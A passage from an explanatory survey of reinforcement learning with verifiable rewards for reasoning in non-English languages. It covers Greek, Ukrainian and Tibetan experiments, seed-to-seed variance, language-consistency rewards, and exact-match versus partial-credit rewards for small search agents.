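Kirouane and Petrocheilos also pre-registered the experiment, fixing their criteria for success before training. Fewer than 10% of responses could lack the answer line, at most 1.5% could leak the answer, and at least 97% had to reason in Greek. They would call obedience trainable only if it rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%.

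One of the four runs received random numbers as rewards. This control matters because, in earlier work on Qwen models, random rewards had produced most of the gains from reinforcement learning. The researchers agreed in advance to withdraw any result that the random run matched.

| Training | Reasons in Greek | No answer line | Answer leaked | Obeys "reason in English" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
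| Fine-tuning only | 98.0% | 24.1% | 3.5% | 44.8% | 73.7% |
| Random reward | 98.1% | 22.1% | 3.6% | 44.1% | 74.0% |
| Correctness, format and termination | 98.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 77.2% |
| The same, plus language | 98.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 45.9% | 77.2% |
| All five rewards | 98.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 53.9% | 77.0% |

All three runs with real rewards nearly eliminated the first two faults, while the random run barely changed them. This is strong evidence that the model learned the format from the rewards. It is less clear what stopped the leaks, because none of the five rewards penalises them directly.

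Obedience rose by 9.1 points with all five rewards but missed the target. It also rose by 4 points in the run without a language or obedience reward, so the obedience reward may account for only part of the 9.1-point gain.

Each run used 2,000 prompts with eight rollouts each and took about 78 GPU-hours, or 39 hours on two GPUs. Many small teams can afford this, though the earlier fine-tuning also needed a large set of worked solutions.

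### How much can a single run show?

The results of repeating an earlier fine-tuning run with only the seed changed led Kirouane and Petrocheilos to make no claim about the rise in accuracy of more than three points. The seed is a number that determines a run's random choices, such as the order of the training data.

| Seed | Accuracy | No answer line |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% |
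| 44 | 76.4% | 3% |

The scores span 7.7 points and have a standard deviation of 4.4. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.4 = 6.2 points. With one run per method, a difference would have to exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If one method were three points better on average, it would still score lower than the other 31% of the time when each is run once.

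To detect a true difference of Δ points with 90% probability, each method needs about

$$n=2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. At σ = 4.4, that means 5 runs per method for a ten-point difference, 11 for 6.3 points and 40 for 3.2 points.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even at 2.3, a difference between single runs would have to exceed 6.4 points. The figure also comes from supervised fine-tuning of one model, and reinforcement-learning runs that start from the same checkpoint may vary less. The repeated experiments in earlier sections had standard deviations from under 1 point to more than 6. At 2 points, the threshold is 5.5, which is still larger than many of the leads those sections reported from single runs. (GDPO's 25-point collapse in maths clears every one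 of these thresholds, but most of its smaller wins and losses would need repeated runs.)

Across 15 pooled runs, models fine-tuned only on examples with reasoning averaged 73.6%, while those then also trained on ordinary conversations averaged 66.7%. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0008), although the runs also used different versions of the data.

Some behaviour varied much less across seeds than accuracy did. All three seeds produced reasoning in Greek, with a typical length of 132 to 152 words. But the share of responses without an answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, so the 24% that reinforcement learning later fixed may have been partly due to an unlucky seed. The random-reward run cannot rule this out, because it started from the same checkpoint.

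Running more seeds would not correct bias in the test problems. On 250 maths problems translated into Greek by people, the original Qwen model scored 95.6% and a fine-tuned version scored 94.0%. On problems translated by a language model, the original scored 90.7% and the fine-tuned version scored 95.1%. The same language model had written the maths solutions used for fine-tuning, which probably made that model's style of Greek easier for the fine-tuned version.

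### When correctness pulls reasoning into English

The Greek model kept reasoning in Greek even without a language reward. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the opposite when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on school maths problems in Ukrainian and rewarded only correctness. The share of Ukrainian words in its responses fell from 83% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. Some rollouts happened to be in English, and these were correct more often, so GRPO reinforced English.

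Whether a model switched languages depended on both the model and the language. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept responding in Ukrainian but largely stopped responding in Thai, while Llama did the reverse. The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Qwen's responses to school maths problems in Korean were still 94% Korean after training on similar problems, but fell to 14.5% when the training also included harder ones.

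A language reward kept Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian but reduced the gain in accuracy. Lowering the sampling temperature during training from 1.0 to 0.8 also prevented the switch to English. In that run, 81% of words stayed Ukrainian and accuracy reached 65.6%, which preserved about 70% of the original gain. But on the harder MATH500 problems, the run gained only 1.8 points, compared with 12 for the model that reasoned in English.

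Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that a correctness reward drove language consistency to zero in a small model. *Think Natively* trained versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on maths in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Consistency fell to 0.00% in all five languages for both models, but it was already low. After initial fine-tuning, only 24% of the smaller model's responses and 14% of the larger model's were entirely in the right language, compared with 98% for the Greek model.

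A high starting share of English makes a switch to English more likely because GRPO can only reinforce English reasoning that the policy produces. Starting share doesn't fully explain the switch, since Llama used mostly Ukrainian words before it switched. How much reward the model gains by switching probably matters more. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave an early Greek model the same questions and varied only the reasoning language, accuracy differed by 1.4 points, so English offered little extra reward. Their training was also short and changed only a small set of added parameters. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the Greek result does not show that other developers can safely leave out a language reward.

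### Strict and soft language rewards

Zhang, Liang and colleagues compared two ways of protecting the language. The soft reward pays 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. Their own method, M-Thinker, uses a strict reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the language or format is wrong}\\ y\,(1+a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

As before, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term a is DeepSeek-V3's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely the reasoning matches one of the model's own correct English solutions. A correct answer in the wrong language therefore ranks below a wrong answer in the right language.

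The table gives averages over the five training languages after one round of training.

| Reward | 1.5B: right language | 1.5B: correct | 1.5B: both | 7B: right language | 7B: correct | 7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 23.7% | 19.2% | 7.4% | 14.1% | 54.9% | 10.7% |
| Correctness only | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 0% |
| Soft | 0% | 46.8% | 0% | 76.0% | 56.6% | 43.1% |
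| Strict (M-Thinker) | 99.2% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 99.2% | 57.2% | 57.0% |

A short calculation suggests why the soft reward worked only on the larger model. If the policy is correct with probability p_E when it reasons in English and p_T in the target language, the target language earns more on average only if

$$0.9\,p_T+0.1>0.9\,p_E$$

This requires an accuracy gap of less than 11 points. The gap between correctness-only training and M-Thinker was 14 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. Among the larger model's five languages, Korean had the widest gap, at 13 points, and was the only one where the soft reward failed completely. Korean also started with almost no consistent responses, which may have contributed to that failure. A developer can estimate this gap before training and choose the language weight accordingly.

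In the table, accuracy with the language reward is 9 to 14 points lower than with a reward for correctness alone, although Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that the language reward restored consistency without reducing accuracy. A second round of M-Thinker training narrowed the gap to between 4 and 7 points, and both models ended up more accurate than before any training. For a user who needs the reasoning in their own language, the last column for each model matters most, and M-Thinker is far ahead there.

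The comparison with English solutions needs a strong judge. Without the comparison in its reward, the smaller model gave correct answers in the right language 34.4% of the time across ten languages. Using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge raised this to 36.9%, but using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B lowered it to 32.9%. A developer without a reliable judge would do better to leave out the comparison and keep the language and correctness checks.

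Larger datasets do not always prevent models from losing accuracy when they are trained to reason in a language other than English. *ReasonXL* (Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on about 2.5 million translated examples per language, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy, language and format, and a penalty for repetition. Both models then reasoned entirely in the target language. In German and Italian, they matched or beat the accuracy of the original models, which had reasoned in English. In Spanish and French, reinforcement learning recovered only 14–59% of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

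### Rewarding meaning in Tibetan

For translations and headlines, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, rewarded similarity in meaning to a reference text. They trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines, using

$$R=1.5\,R_{\text{sim}}+1.0\,R_{\text{lang}}$$

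To compute the first term, an embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the program measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The program sets similarity below a threshold to 0 and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. The language term is 1 if the answer's script is consistent and 0 if the answer mixes languages.

This reward is not purely rule-based, because the embedding model is a neural network. But that model was trained on Chinese–Tibetan translations, which may be easier to find than human judgements of answers.

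Zhang, Liu and colleagues call the script check a hard constraint, but in their formula it is a weighted reward. A mixed-language answer still gets a higher reward than one that passes the check if its rescaled similarity is more than 0.67 higher. Even so, removing the check cut the final similarity from 0.62 to 0.23 when the reward combined embedding similarity with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. The best result, 0.72, came from embedding similarity and the script check without BLEU. This comparison favours the embedding reward, because the test used the same kind of score.

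The next table compares this training with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of answers. CMRC tests Chinese reading comprehension.

| Task | Method | Similarity | Preferred by the judge | CMRC average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Fine-tuning | 0.828 | 59.2% | 41.8 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.716 | 33.5% | 47.0 |
| Headlines | Fine-tuning | 0.650 | 35.1% | 44.2 |
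| | Reinforcement learning | 0.640 | 51.2% | 45.1 |

Fine-tuning scored higher on similarity in both tasks, although only reinforcement learning had optimised similarity directly. Fine-tuning was clearly better for translation, but the judge preferred the headlines from reinforcement learning. That preference is tentative evidence, since no Tibetan readers checked the judge's verdicts.

Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's Chinese ability than fine-tuning did, especially after translation training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues credit the semantic reward and constrained updates, but fine-tuning also used a learning rate 40 times as high and three passes through the data instead of one. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and fewer passes would show how much of the difference comes from the method. Adding a length reward for translation did not improve quality and lowered the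 CMRC score by about two points.

### A search agent with 0.8 billion parameters

Small models add another difficulty, because they may rarely earn an all-or-nothing reward. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rewards:

- **Exact match:** 1 if the answer matches a reference after standard clean-up, and 0 otherwise.
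- **F1:** partial credit for words shared with the reference. "Marie Skłodowska Curie" earns 0.8 if the reference is "Marie Curie".
- **F1 with a floor:** the same, but an answer with no shared words still earns 0.1 if its format is valid.

They ran each reward with three seeds and tested the models on seven sets of questions. The runs had different lengths, so the main comparison uses each run's best checkpoint from the first 180 steps, which all nine runs completed. Scores are based on exact match, and the untrained model scored 9.2%.

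| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average | Average over full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% |
| F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% | 31.8% |
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 29.4% |

Training on exact match gave the lowest exact-match score with every seed. If the rewards made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last all three times with a probability of 3.7%, and the probability that any one of the three rewards would is 11%. Jayadas and colleagues designed the experiment to test exact match but had not pre-registered a prediction that it would come last. They also chose checkpoints using the test questions, which can inflate every score. In the longest run, the model trained on exact match recovered to 31.8% and overtook the one trained on F1 with a floor, so models may just learn more slowly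 from exact match.

They suggest this happened because too many groups gave no signal. Only about 4.7% of rollouts matched exactly at the start. If all questions were equally hard, 79% of groups of five would contain no match. In those groups, F1 can still separate wrong answers that share different numbers of words with the reference. With groups of 16, 46% would contain no match, so larger groups might help as much as a different reward.

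Jayadas and colleagues did not record how much rewards varied within groups, so the explanation remains unproven. But exact match produced the smallest gradients with every seed, as we would expect if the explanation were right. Agents trained with exact match failed to finish 22.8% of their attempts at questions needing several searches, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with a floor. Among finished attempts with two searches, the exact-match agents were the most accurate. Much of their deficit therefore came from not finishing, perhaps because exact match scores both a wrong answer and no answer as zero.

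Partial credit does not always help. It brought no lasting benefit in the unit-test experiments described earlier, where larger models had more complete successes to learn from. Jayadas and colleagues also cite a study of search agents with at least three billion parameters in which an F1 reward did worse than an exact-match reward because the policy stopped giving answers. Logging the share of groups with identical rewards during the first few training steps would show whether a model earns exact matches often enough to learn from them.
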